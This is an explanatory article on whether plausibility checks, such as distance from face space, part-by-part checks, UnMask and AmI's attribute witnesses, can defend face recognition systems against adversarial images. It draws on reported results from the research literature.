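# Checking that a face recognition input is a plausible face

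## How face recognition works and where a plausibility check would sit

Face recognition automatically matches a face in an image to a person. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to compare travellers with their documents, and investigators use it to search photograph archives. The matching runs on neural networks, and researchers have found that people can often mislead these networks with images that look ordinary to everybody else. An adversarial image is one that someone has made or altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. An example would be a passport photograph with changes too faint to see that stop the system from matching it to its holder.

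A plausibility check, one proposed defence, rejects any input that does not look like a real face, whatever identity the recognition system assigns to it. Before anyone trusts the match, the check confirms that the picture contains a face whose eyes, nose, mouth and head shape look real. How much this could add depends on what the recognition system already does with an image.

### From the camera to the decision

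*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides face recognition into two phases. At enrolment, the system takes a photograph of a known person and stores a compact numerical description of it. At recognition, it computes the same kind of description for a new image and compares the two. Verification compares the new image with one enrolled person, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Identification searches a whole collection. The technology is very accurate on ordinary images. The paper cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which leading systems missed an enrolled person in only 0.13% of searches through 12.4 million faces.

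A face recognition system passes an image through several models. The first is the face detector, which decides whether the image contains a face and draws a box around it. MTCNN, a widely used detector, chains three small networks. The first network proposes candidate boxes, the second refines them, and the third refines them again and places five landmarks in each (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2023, *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*). Landmarks are located points on a face, and the usual five are the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

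The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the image until the landmarks fall on standard positions, and crops the result. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recogniser that Google researchers published in 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%. That removes about two thirds of its errors.

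The aligned crop goes to the recogniser, a model that turns it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the face. Two faces match when their embeddings are close enough. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of the technology, describes a typical modern system in which a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values yields five landmarks, then a crop of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), then 512 numbers, and finally a single score. Da Hora also notes that this architecture has stayed stable while its components improved, so a check that fits it today should still work when the recogniser is replaced.

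### Embeddings and thresholds

The modern form of the embedding owes much to *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), which trained a network so that photographs of one person give embeddings close together and photographs of different people give embeddings far apart. The network's last step scales every embedding to length one, so all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) kept embeddings at length one but used 512 numbers for each instead of 128. It trained the network on the angle between each embedding and a learned direction for the person shown, which is roughly the centre of that person's embeddings. ArcFace became one of the standard recognisers, and much of the attack research targets it.

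On a sphere only direction matters, so the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The system declares a match when the result is above a chosen threshold. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) uses a threshold of 0.36 for ArcFace, which gives a false accept rate of 0.1%. This means that the system wrongly declares one in a thousand pairs of different people to be the same person.

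A real ArcFace embedding has 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a phone has stored (0.6, 0.8, 0) for its owner, and a new photograph of the owner in different light gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both vectors have length one, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is above the threshold of 0.36, so the phone unlocks. A stranger's photograph gives (0, 0.28, 0.96), for a similarity of 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, and the phone stays locked. A similarity of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. This is a stricter threshold in 512 dimensions than in three, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle apart.

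The operator has to choose a threshold for each system. A higher threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more rightful users. Identification needs a much stricter threshold than verification. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, a stranger's photograph would match about 12,400 people in a collection of 12.4 million. Thresholds also differ between recognisers. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) set four recognisers to the same 1% false accept rate on aligned crops and got thresholds between 0.179 and 0.467. One of the four, MobileFace, needed a threshold of 0.288 on aligned crops but 0.402 on whole photographs. A defence that crops or retouches the image before recognition therefore changes the scores, and the operator has to set the threshold again.

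### Why the score cannot report "no face"

A recogniser applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations to an array of pixels. It produces 512 numbers for any array of the right size, even an image of a brick wall or random noise, and has no output reserved for inputs that are not faces. The final scaling puts these numbers on the same sphere as the embeddings of real faces, so their similarity to every stored embedding can still be calculated.

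*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the detector wrongly draws a box around something that is not a face, the recogniser still maps the contents to a known identity unless a later step intervenes. The threshold is such a step, but it is a weak check for this purpose. A low score may mean a different person or no person. Pixels that look nothing like the person could in principle produce a high score, because the score measures only whether the embedding points in the right direction.

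The same researchers noticed that the embeddings of faces too blurred, dark or covered to recognise tend to cluster in one region of the sphere, whoever the faces belong to. They measured each image's distance from the centre of that region and let the system answer "unsure" when the distance was small. In single-image recognition, at a very strict false accept rate of one in 100,000, this cut errors by 58%. Their work also showed that a detector's confidence that a face is present differs from the recogniser's ability to tell whose face it is. But these images were of poor quality, not made by an attacker. An attacker who wants to pass for somebody else tries to bring the embedding close to that person's, which presumably puts it well away from the region of unrecognisable faces, so measuring distance from that region should do little to expose him.

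### The vocabulary of attack

Attackers aim either to impersonate someone or to evade recognition. In impersonation, the attacker wants to be matched with a specific other person, as when a thief unlocks a stolen phone by passing as its owner. In evasion, the attacker wants to avoid being matched with himself, as when a man on a watchlist walks past a camera without setting off an alarm. Papers also call evasion "obfuscation" or "dodging".

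Evasion attacks can make a face recognition system reject nearly all genuine matches. Deb and colleagues tested ArcFace on 485,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, with the threshold set for a 0.1% false accept rate. ArcFace accepted 99.82% of the pairs without an attack, 0.17% under the most effective of six evasion attacks, and about 70% under the least effective.

Attacks also differ in where they enter the chain. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) separates digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has taken the picture, from physical attacks, which put something on or near the face beforehand, such as printed glasses or a sticker. A plausibility check receives both as pixels, but a physical attack has to still work after the camera captures it and usually covers a visible patch of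 the face.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as his goal. In a white-box attack, he knows the model's internals, for example because he has downloaded an open-source recogniser, and can calculate how each pixel changes the score. In a black-box attack, he can see only outputs, such as the match scores a commercial service returns for the pictures he uploads. Black-box attackers often prepare their images on a substitute model and rely on the effect carrying over to the target. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues tested levels of knowledge between these extremes and found that knowing the target network's design helps an attacker considerably more than knowing its training data.

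In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to pass it as well as fool the recognition system. For example, someone who knows that a door system raises an alarm when it finds no face will adjust his image until the detector still reports one. Adaptive attacks are the hard test for any defence, and Tong and colleagues note that they have broken many of the published defences against digital attacks. A defence's high success rate against non-adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will hold.

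### Three places for a check

The obvious place for a plausibility check is before the recogniser. The face detector already does a crude check there by rejecting images in which it finds no face, and Singh and colleagues describe security systems that raise a "no face alarm" when this happens. A plausibility check would go further and test whether the parts of the face are present and in order, with two eyes above a nose, a mouth below it and a jaw line around them. It would need a separate model, called a feature extractor, to find these parts. The extractor could locate landmarks, often many more than five, or perform face parsing, which labels each pixel as eye, nose, mouth, skin, hair and so on. The five landmarks used for alignment would not be enough, because MTCNN's last network places five points in every box it refines, so their presence is only weak evidence of a face. They also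 carry no information about whether the skin and lips around them look real.

A check can also sit inside the recogniser, where it tests whether the network based its match on the facial parts or on something else, such as a coloured pattern on a spectacle frame. An image could pass the first kind of check and fail this one. Kim and colleagues explain that a deep recogniser blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one embedding, which makes it hard to work out afterwards which cues produced a match. The check also requires access to the recogniser's internals, which a customer of a closed commercial service does not normally have.

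The third option drops the separate check and recognises the person from parts of the face. If the system compares eyes with eyes and mouths with mouths, an input without usable eyes or a mouth gives it nothing to compare. In a sense, this returns to older practice. The first attempts, in the 1960s, relied on landmarks that people marked by hand. Kim and colleagues also describe a later component-based system, by Heisele and others, that combined local features from separate parts of the face to cope with partial covering and changes of pose. That work did not address adversarial images, but it shows that recognition from parts is possible. Unlike the other two options, this one requires replacing the recogniser.

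### Missed attacks and false alarms

Wherever it sits, a check can let an adversarial image through or reject a genuine one. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine images it rejects. The false accept rate from earlier instead measures how often the recogniser matches strangers by accident. Most checks compute their own score and compare it with a threshold, so a stricter setting catches more attacks but also rejects more honest users. The detector in FaceGuard, which runs before the recogniser, works this way.

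Because attacks are rare, even a check with a low false alarm rate can stop many more rightful users than attackers. If an entrance handles 10,000 attempts a day, ten of them attacks, a check with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate stops about ten attackers and about a hundred rightful users. A guard who answers the alarms finds a rightful user about ten times out of eleven, and may well stop taking the alarms seriously. An attack that the check misses may still fail, since the image also has to make the recogniser give the wrong answer.

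People disagree about whether a plausibility check can reach useful rates on both counts. Supporters hold that adversarial images tend to have faults in features that people can name, such as an eye of the wrong shape, a mouth out of place, or a patch where skin should be. Critics reply that many have no such fault, because an attacker usually tries to keep the image looking close to the original. In the comparison by Deb and colleagues, the average structural similarity between altered and original images, on a scale where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.55 for one attack to 0.91 for another, so a check may find plenty of faults after some attacks and hardly any after others. Critics also object that the check depends on a feature extractor, which is normally a neural network too. It can misplace a jaw line on an unaltered photograph taken in bad light, and an attacker can target it along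 with the recogniser. Singh and colleagues built images that fooled a face detector and a recogniser at once, though in a small white-box experiment with five people.

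## The case for checking the face before recognising it

A face recogniser has no way to reject a picture that isn't a plausible face, and supporters of a plausibility check want to add one. If people are asked who is in a picture of a brick wall, or of a face whose mouth sits above its eyes, most will object to the picture instead of offering a name. The brain may have a similar check. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, cite recordings from monkeys in which some cells responded to a particular identity and others to the presence of any face.

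A separate check also has practical advantages. The most popular defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the recogniser on adversarial images alongside ordinary ones. Kilany and Mahfouz report that this takes longer than ordinary training and leaves the recogniser vulnerable to other types of attack. A separate check leaves the recogniser unchanged, so a company can add one to a system it bought. If the check relies only on a description of genuine faces, its developers do not need to collect adversarial images, and it is not limited to the attacks they knew about. It can also give a reason for refusing an image, such as "no mouth found", which a guard can confirm by looking.

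### Is this a face at all?

Turk and Pentland's system decided whether an image was a face before deciding whose face it was. It treated an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Faces share a general layout, so their images occupy only a small part of that space.

Turk and Pentland averaged a set of training faces and subtracted the average from each one. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Each direction is itself an image that looks like a ghostly face, which they called an eigenface. In many of their tests, they kept seven eigenfaces from 16 training faces. "Face space" is the set of all images formed by adding eigenfaces, in any amounts, to the average face.

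For a new image Γ, an average face Ψ and eigenfaces u₁ to u_M, the system calculates:

Φ = Γ − Ψ

ω_k = u_k · Φ

Φ_f = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω_M u_M

ε² = |Φ − Φ_f|²

Φ is the image's difference from the average face. The weights ω measure how much of each eigenface Φ contains, and the system recognises people by comparing these weights with stored ones. Φ_f is the part of Φ that the eigenfaces can reproduce. The distance from face space, ε, is the length of the remainder, Φ − Φ_f.

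Suppose each image has two pixels, the average face is (50, 50), and there is one eigenface, (0.6, 0.8), so face space is a line. The system has stored a weight of 20 for Ann. A new photograph of her, (63, 65), differs from the average by (13, 15), so its weight is 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 15 = 19.8. The eigenface accounts for (11.88, 15.84) of that difference, which leaves (1.12, −0.84), so the photograph is a distance of 1.4 from face space.

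The image (94, 42) differs from the average by (44, −8), so its weight is 0.6 × 44 − 0.8 × 8 = 20, the same as Ann's. But the eigenface accounts for only (12, 16) of that difference, which leaves (32, −24), a distance of 40. A system that compared only weights would rate this image a closer match to Ann than her real photograph is.

Turk and Pentland set one threshold for the distance from a known person and another for the distance from face space, which gives four cases. With both thresholds at 5, they look like this:

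| Image | Weight (Ann's is 20) | Distance from face space | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (63, 65) | 19.8 | 1.4 | Ann |
| (53, 54) | 5 | 0 | A face, but not Ann's |
| (94, 42) | 20 | 40 | Not a face, despite matching Ann |
| (90, 20) | 0 | 50 | Not a face |

The third case matters most for security. Turk and Pentland observed that most recognition systems would report it as a match, and that a potentially unlimited number of images can share one set of weights. In their demonstration, two faces had distances of 29.8 and 58.5, while a non-face image had a distance of 5,217.4. Both faces came from the training set, so their short distances are unsurprising, but the gap is still very large.

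They also hoped that the second threshold would let the system reject fewer rightful users. When they tightened the match threshold until every accepted match was correct, the system rejected 19% of images when the lighting varied, 39% when the tilt of the head varied and 60% when the size of the head varied. If the distance from face space rules out some false matches, the operator can use a looser match threshold.

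None of this involved images made to deceive, and a faint alteration to a face is much harder to catch than a picture of a brick wall. Turk and Pentland cite earlier work in which 40 eigenfaces reproduced face photographs taken in controlled conditions with an error of about 2% per pixel. Attack researchers often allow changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 3%. Even if the eigenfaces could account for none of that change, the typical error would rise only from about 2% to just under 4%. Ordinary differences in lighting and pose could easily raise it as much.

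### Projecting onto a learned face manifold

Face space is flat, because it contains only sums of fixed images. Such sums badly reproduce some of the ways real faces vary, such as how the edge of the nose moves across the picture when a head turns. Neural networks can instead learn a curved surface, called a manifold, of realistic face images.

Zhou, Liang and Chen (2020), in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, trained a network on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, none of them adversarial. Their system shrinks each input face from 128 by 128 pixels to 32 by 32, which removes much of the fine detail that a faint attack alters. The network then fills in new detail from what it has learned about faces, producing 1,000 versions with random variations. The recogniser receives the version closest to the input instead of the input itself.

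Networks of this type usually learn to copy their input as exactly as possible. Zhou and colleagues dropped that goal because an exact copy would include the attack. They used a second network to check whether each output looked like a real photograph.

The defence was tested on 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person twice. The attack, called PGD, alters an image in many small steps that each push the recogniser further towards a wrong answer. Without the defence, the recogniser classified 0.3% of the pairs correctly. With it, the recogniser classified 82.8% correctly when the attacker knew the recogniser but not the defence, and 57.3% when the attacker knew both.

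The defence also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 99.2% to 96.3%. All of that loss came from pairs showing the same person, of which the system missed 7.3% instead of 0.8%. At that rate, a phone's owner would fail to unlock it about once in fourteen attempts.

This method repairs images but never rejects them. It would become a plausibility check if the system also measured how far the chosen version was from the original and rejected the image when the distance was large. This check would do little against an attack that produces a believable face. Zhou and colleagues built such an attack, which searches along the manifold, and accuracy under it was 66.7%. The resulting images were still faces, though some looked noticeably different from the original person.

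### Checking the parts one by one

The distance from face space is a single number that doesn't show why an image is far from that space. People who assess the quality of face photographs can use either a unified score for the whole image or component measures, which each rate one aspect, such as whether the mouth is closed (*FaceOracle*, 2025).

The ISO/IEC standard 29794-5 (2025) defines a set of component measures. Software that follows it detects the face, estimates landmarks and parses the image. It then measures, among other things, whether there is a single face, whether the eyes are open and visible, whether anything covers the mouth, and how large the head is. The standard covers live images taken for immediate verification as well as passport photographs, according to *OFIQ Frequently Asked Questions* from eu-LISA, the agency that manages the European Union's large IT systems. It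 is meant to catch poor photographs, not attacks, but it shows that much of the technology needed for a part check already exists.

*Face Image Quality Measures in OFIQ* (Tams, 2023) describes how the developers of the standard's open-source reference software chose their methods. They calculated the distance between the eyes from landmarks and corrected it for head turn, which makes the eyes appear closer together. They detected headwear from the share of pixels that face parsing labelled as a head covering. To check whether the eyes were open, they tried a ratio based on the eye's shape, but a neural network trained on about 28,000 images was the most accurate.

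A part check against adversarial images could work as follows. The steps are an illustration assembled from components like these, not a published system.

1. Run the face detector and reject the image unless it finds exactly one face.
2. Run a face-parsing model and a landmark model. The jaw line from the landmarks and the top edge of the hair or skin from the parsing form the outline of the head.
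3. Test presence and count. The parsed image must contain two separate eye regions, one nose and one mouth.
4. Test size. Divide the width of each part by the distance between the eyes, so that it does not matter how close the person stood, and compare the result with the range in genuine photographs.
5. Test symmetry. After correcting for the tilt and turn of the head, the eyes should be similar in size and height, and the nose and mouth should lie near the midline.
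6. Test arrangement. The eyes should be above the nose and the nose above the mouth, all inside the outline of the head.
7. If any test fails, reject the image and report which one.

If the eyes are 36 pixels apart and the mouth is 28 pixels wide, the ratio of mouth width to eye distance is 0.78. Suppose this ratio falls between 0.6 and 1.3 in nearly all genuine photographs. This mouth passes, but one 70 pixels wide has a ratio of 1.94 and fails with the message "mouth too wide".

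An image is rejected if it fails any one test, so each added test causes more false alarms. Ten independent tests that each wrongly fail 0.5% of genuine images would together reject 4.9% of them. Genuine users wearing a medical mask or dark glasses would also fail the presence test. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) treats two open eyes as essential to a good photograph but warns that the size and shape of eyes vary with ethnicity and age. A narrow permitted range for eye size would therefore reject some groups more often than others, but a wider one would let more faults through. All of this assumes that the extractor finds the parts of the face correctly.

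Research on computer-generated faces gives some evidence that tests of arrangement and symmetry can work. *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied faces generated by a neural network from random numbers. The eyes and mouths were convincing but sometimes slightly misplaced. The researchers located 68 landmarks on each face, moved them to a standard position and gave the 136 coordinates to a simple classifier. Given a random real face and a random generated one, the classifier would rank the generated one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (2020) used a finer symmetry test, checking for reflections that differ between the two eyes.

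The study by Yang and colleagues only indirectly supports checking adversarial images. They trained their classifier on both real and invented faces, so it needed examples of what it was meant to catch. Most of the invented faces it missed had no visible defects. It also flagged some real faces, possibly because a strong expression or a covered feature had misplaced the landmarks. An adversarial image made from a photograph of a real person has its features in the right places unless the attack moves them.

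A stronger argument is that checking the face first can show what is wrong with the image. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *FaceQvec*, automated 25 separate tests of whether a photograph is acceptable for an official document, so that the operator can see which fault to correct. According to the OFIQ project's page *Face Image Quality Assessment*, component measures can also give useful feedback to the person in front of the camera. Someone wrongly refused at a gate can then open their eyes or take off their hat and try again, though an attacker can use the same feedback to learn what to fix.

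Explanations can go beyond a fixed list of parts. *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance* (2026) uses AI models that handle both images and text to write detailed descriptions of faces, then trains an attack detector with them. But the prompts are tailored to different types of attack, so the method loses the advantage of not needing to know the attacks in advance.

### UnMask, a part check for objects

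The most similar published method to the part check is *UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which protects a system that recognises objects. The paper starts with a picture of a bicycle that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it a bird. The picture still shows wheels and a saddle, and no beak or wings.

UnMask works in four steps. The classifier first predicts a class. A separate model, Mask R-CNN, then finds the parts in the picture. UnMask compares these with a list of the parts that the predicted class should have, using the Jaccard similarity:

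s = (number of parts on both lists) / (number of parts on either list)

If the distance d = 1 − s is below a threshold, UnMask accepts the prediction. Otherwise it treats the image as adversarial and chooses the class whose list best fits the parts it found.

Suppose the list for "bird" is beak, wing, tail, head and eye. If the extractor finds the beak, wing and head on a real bird, the bird scores 3/5, which is a distance of 0.4. None of the altered bicycle's parts are on the list, so its distance is 1. With a threshold of 0.7, UnMask accepts the bird and rejects the bicycle. It then identifies "bicycle" as the best fit for the wheels and saddle.

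Freitas and colleagues trained the extractor on PASCAL-Part, which has 9,323 images with 180,423 outlined parts. They tested UnMask on photographs from Flickr, in sets of three or five classes, with two classifiers and four attacks at two strengths each. The attacker knew the classifier but did not know about UnMask, so the attacks were not adaptive.

In the best-known result, UnMask detected 96.75% of adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 9.66%. At that rate, an entrance that handles 10,000 rightful users a day would stop nearly a thousand of them. UnMask also assigned up to 93% of adversarial images to the correct class, but only 55% in one five-class test against a stronger attack. *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning* (Xiong, 2021) later added layers that filter noise inside the network, which raised average accuracy against one of the harder attacks from 61.88% to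 77.42%.

### Two people have the same parts

UnMask did best when the classes had few parts in common. The 96.75% result came from a set of three classes that shared 6.89% of their parts. Detection was worse in another three-class set with 50% overlap than in a five-class set with 23.53% overlap. Freitas and colleagues argue that a low overlap is a fair test, because in many uses confusing a dog with a cat matters little, as long as the system does not confuse a car with a person.

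In face recognition, every mistake that matters is a confusion between two people, who have the same parts. UnMask's table has a single list for "person", which includes eyes, ears, nose, mouth and hair. The expected parts are therefore the same whether the recogniser answers Ann or Ben, and the similarity s depends only on the parts in the image. UnMask also has no basis for choosing another name in its final step, because every enrolled person fits the parts equally well.

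So the method loses its main strength, detecting when the picture contradicts the prediction. Suppose Ben faintly alters a photograph of himself so that the recogniser matches it to Ann. The extractor finds two eyes, a nose and a mouth, as it would on Ann, so the check cannot detect that the identity is wrong. It can still reject a random pattern that happens to match Ann, the third of Turk and Pentland's cases, because such a pattern has no eyes or mouth.

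Making the lists more personal would help a little. If Ann's record listed a mole on her left cheek and no beard, a bearded impostor would not match it. But many people share such traits, and people grow and shave off beards. Exact measurements of each person's eyes, nose and mouth would distinguish people better, but comparing those with Ann's record would already be recognising her from her parts.

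## The case for checking which features the recogniser used

A list of facial parts cannot show that the recogniser has mistaken Ben for Ann, but the way the recogniser reaches its answer might. If it identified Ben correctly until he faintly altered his photograph, and now identifies him as Ann, the new answer can hardly be based on his eyes, nose and mouth, which are almost unchanged. Checking which features the recogniser used could therefore catch him even though nothing in the picture looks wrong.

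*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduces such a check, called AmI. In the paper's opening example, a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher is changed too slightly for people to see, and VGG-Face, a widely used recogniser, identifies her as the actor A.J. Buckley, a mistake people would hardly make. Tao and colleagues argue that the network gets the wrong name from patterns people cannot perceive, whereas on an ordinary photograph it probably relies on visible features such as eye colour and the shape of the nose. AmI therefore tests whether the recogniser's answer stays the same when visible features are given more weight. If the answer changes, AmI rejects the image.

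AmI needs access to the recogniser's internals, but once it is running it does not have to find the eyes or nose in each new image, so it needs no feature extractor.

### Finding the neurons behind each part

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron calculates a value, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. AmI looks for the neurons most closely tied to each of four parts of the face: the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. Tao and colleagues call these neurons "attribute witnesses".

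The AmI researchers used only 10 photographs to find the neurons that respond to parts of the face. A landmark program outlined the parts in each photograph, and a person labelled the outlines. A neural network could have done the labelling, but the researchers avoided this because its errors might have obscured whether the idea worked. The labelling only has to be done once, and the same labelled photographs can be reused for other recognisers. Still, the published results show how AmI performs when a person has made sure the parts are marked correctly.

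For the nose, the search works as follows:

1. Start with one photograph, the base image, and paste other people's noses into it. Keep the neurons whose activations change a lot.
2. Paste the nose from the base image into photographs of other people. Keep the neurons whose activations stay close to what they were on the base image.
3. The witnesses are the neurons that pass both tests.

In symbols, with f_j for the activation of neuron j:

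Δ_swap(j) = |f_j(base image) − f_j(base image with another nose)|

Δ_keep(j) = |f_j(base image) − f_j(another face with the base nose)|

witnesses = {j : Δ_swap(j) > median} ∩ {j : Δ_keep(j) ≤ median}

Each median is taken over all neurons in the same layer. A majority vote across the 10 photographs then removes neurons that passed by luck. As an example of how the two tests combine, an invented layer of six neurons has medians of 0.5 for the swap test and 0.45 for the keep test.

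| Neuron | Change when the nose is swapped | Change when only the nose is kept | Witness for the nose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | No, it reacts to the whole face |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No, it reacts to very little |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |

The first test shows that when the nose changes, the neuron changes. Tao and colleagues also wanted to show the reverse, that when the neuron changes, the nose has changed. They could not test that directly because they controlled the pictures, not the neurons, so they tested the logically equivalent statement that when the nose stays the same, so does the neuron.

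They pasted in other noses instead of covering the nose with a black rectangle because a rectangle shows how neurons respond when a nose is missing, but identity depends on which nose a person has.

Few neurons qualified as witnesses. VGG-Face has between 64 and 4,096 neurons in a layer, but each part of the face had fewer than 20 witnesses in every layer, and some layers had none. Parts sometimes shared a witness, and in the first layer a single neuron was the witness for all four.

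To check the witnesses' quality, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' activations whether a part was present in an image. On new images from the same collection, it was right between 93.5% and 99% of the time, depending on the part. A classifier that used VGG-Face's own face description, a layer of 4,096 neurons, was right between 83% and 95.5% of the time. The advantage was smaller on a collection showing other people, where accuracy for the right eye was 84.5% with the witnesses and 83.5% with the face description. But this experiment tested whether a part such as a nose was present, a question the researchers had set aside when they rejected the black rectangle. A neuron could signal the presence of a nose perfectly without carrying any information about whose nose it is.

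### Steering the recogniser towards the parts

AmI runs every image through two copies of the recogniser. One is the original. In the other, the "attribute-steered" copy, AmI increases the activations of witnesses and reduces those of other neurons, layer by layer. This requires no new training. The formulas for a neuron with activation v are:

weakening: v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ)) · v

strengthening: v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v

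Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, and min is presumably the smallest of those activations. Weakening applies only to non-witnesses with activations above μ. Tao and colleagues set α to 100, β to 60 and ε to 1.15, and chose β and ε using 100 ordinary images.

These settings weaken non-witnesses only gently. A non-witness ten standard deviations above the mean keeps e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its activation. Strengthening multiplies a witness's activation by a factor between 1.15 and 2.15, and a smaller β makes that factor rise faster.

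In some layers, the activations form a grid that corresponds to positions in the image. In the steered copy, AmI also trims the edge of this grid for non-witnesses and stretches the rest back to full size, for example from 28 by 28 to 24 by 24 and back. Tao and colleagues included this step to disrupt the patterns that attacks exploit.

If the original recogniser and the steered copy give the same name, AmI accepts it. Otherwise, it rejects the image. Suppose that on Ben's altered photograph, Ann's score gets 2 points from witnesses and 6 from other neurons, while Ben's gets 5 and 2. The original recogniser names Ann, by 8 to 7. The steered copy multiplies the witnesses' points by 1.3 and the others by 0.9. Ann now has 2.6 + 5.4 = 8.0 and Ben has 6.5 + 1.8 = 8.3, so the copy names Ben and AmI rejects the image. On an unaltered photograph, Ben might lead by 9 to 5, and changes of this size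 would not alter the result. In a real network, the effects pass through many layers, so they are much harder to predict.

VGG-Face, as used here, chooses a name from a fixed list. A recogniser that returns embeddings would need a different definition of agreement, such as both copies matching the same person in the collection.

### Results and ablations

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each. One attack puts a visible patch on the face, and another adds a pair of printed glasses. Three attacks by Carlini and Wagner limit the number of changed pixels, the total change and the largest change to any pixel, respectively. The last two alter the whole image to make the recogniser give a wrong name, one in a single step and the other in several small steps. The researchers tried two names for each of the five attacks that aim at a chosen name, which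 made twelve tests.

AmI detected 94% of adversarial images on average and raised false alarms on 9.91% of genuine ones. The researchers compared it with feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours, smooths the image and checks whether the recogniser's answer changes. Feature squeezing detected 55%, with a false alarm rate of 23.32%. On 1,000 photographs from a separate collection, the false alarm rate was 8.97% for AmI and 28.43% for feature squeezing. AmI was clearly better, but its false alarm rate was still about as high as UnMask's.

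The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributes. The detection rates below are averages over the twelve tests.

| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Witnesses from the swap test only | 95% | 20.41% |
| Witnesses from the keep test only | 90% | 30.61% |
| Weakening only | 89% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
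| No left-eye witnesses | 92% | 18.37% |
| No right-eye witnesses | 90% | 18.08% |
| No nose witnesses | 93% | 27.41% |
| No mouth witnesses | 91% | 20.99% |

The first three rows support using both tests. Either test alone detects about as many attacks as the two together, but at two or three times the false alarm rate. Each test alone selects roughly half the neurons in a layer, so the steered copy strengthens many that have little to do with the face part and starts to misidentify ordinary faces.

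Strengthening alone caught only 8% and 19% of the visible patch attacks, while weakening alone caught 94% and 97%. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, asked in a published review why the two should differ so much if only the ratio between witnesses and other neurons matters. The trimming and stretching may be part of the answer. Tao and colleagues counted that step as weakening, and since the weakening formula changes activations only slightly, the step could explain much of weakening's success. It applies to nearly every neuron in the affected layers and uses no information about noses or mouths beyond sparing the few witnesses. They did not test it separately in their ablations.

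The last four rows show that AmI depends on having the right set of parts. Tao and colleagues conclude that it is robust to the choice of parts, because removing one part's witnesses lowers detection by less than 5 percentage points in most tests. But the false alarm rate roughly doubles, and without the nose it nearly triples. AmI also has no witnesses for the jaw, the ears or the hair.

The same reviewer noted that eyes, nose and mouth are separate, and asked what would happen with features that overlap them, such as beards and glasses, which are hard to swap cleanly between photographs. Tao and colleagues report that AmI still detected attacks on images with beards and glasses, although they had extracted no witnesses for either. Another reviewer asked how consistent the witnesses were from one photograph to the next, and why the researchers had used only 10.

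### Do genuine matches rest on visible parts?

AmI works only if the recogniser uses visible parts of the face when it is right and other patterns when an attacker has misled it.

Some evidence suggests that particular neurons stand for particular features. *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021) found that a network trained only to identify people had also learned many facial attributes, with the information about them concentrated in a few neurons. However, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) found that differences between people accounted for an average of 69.1% of the variation in a single neuron's response, and that different neurons carried different information about identity. So a small group of neurons may well track the nose while evidence of identity is spread across the whole layer. If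 so, weakening every neuron except the witnesses for particular features would discard genuine evidence along with whatever the attacker added.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a more general reason for doubt in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial images to "non-robust features", which are patterns that help a model predict correctly but that people cannot interpret and small changes can destroy. In one experiment, they altered each picture so that a model would put it in a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new model trained on these pictures classified ordinary pictures correctly much of the time, so the faint patterns must have carried real information.

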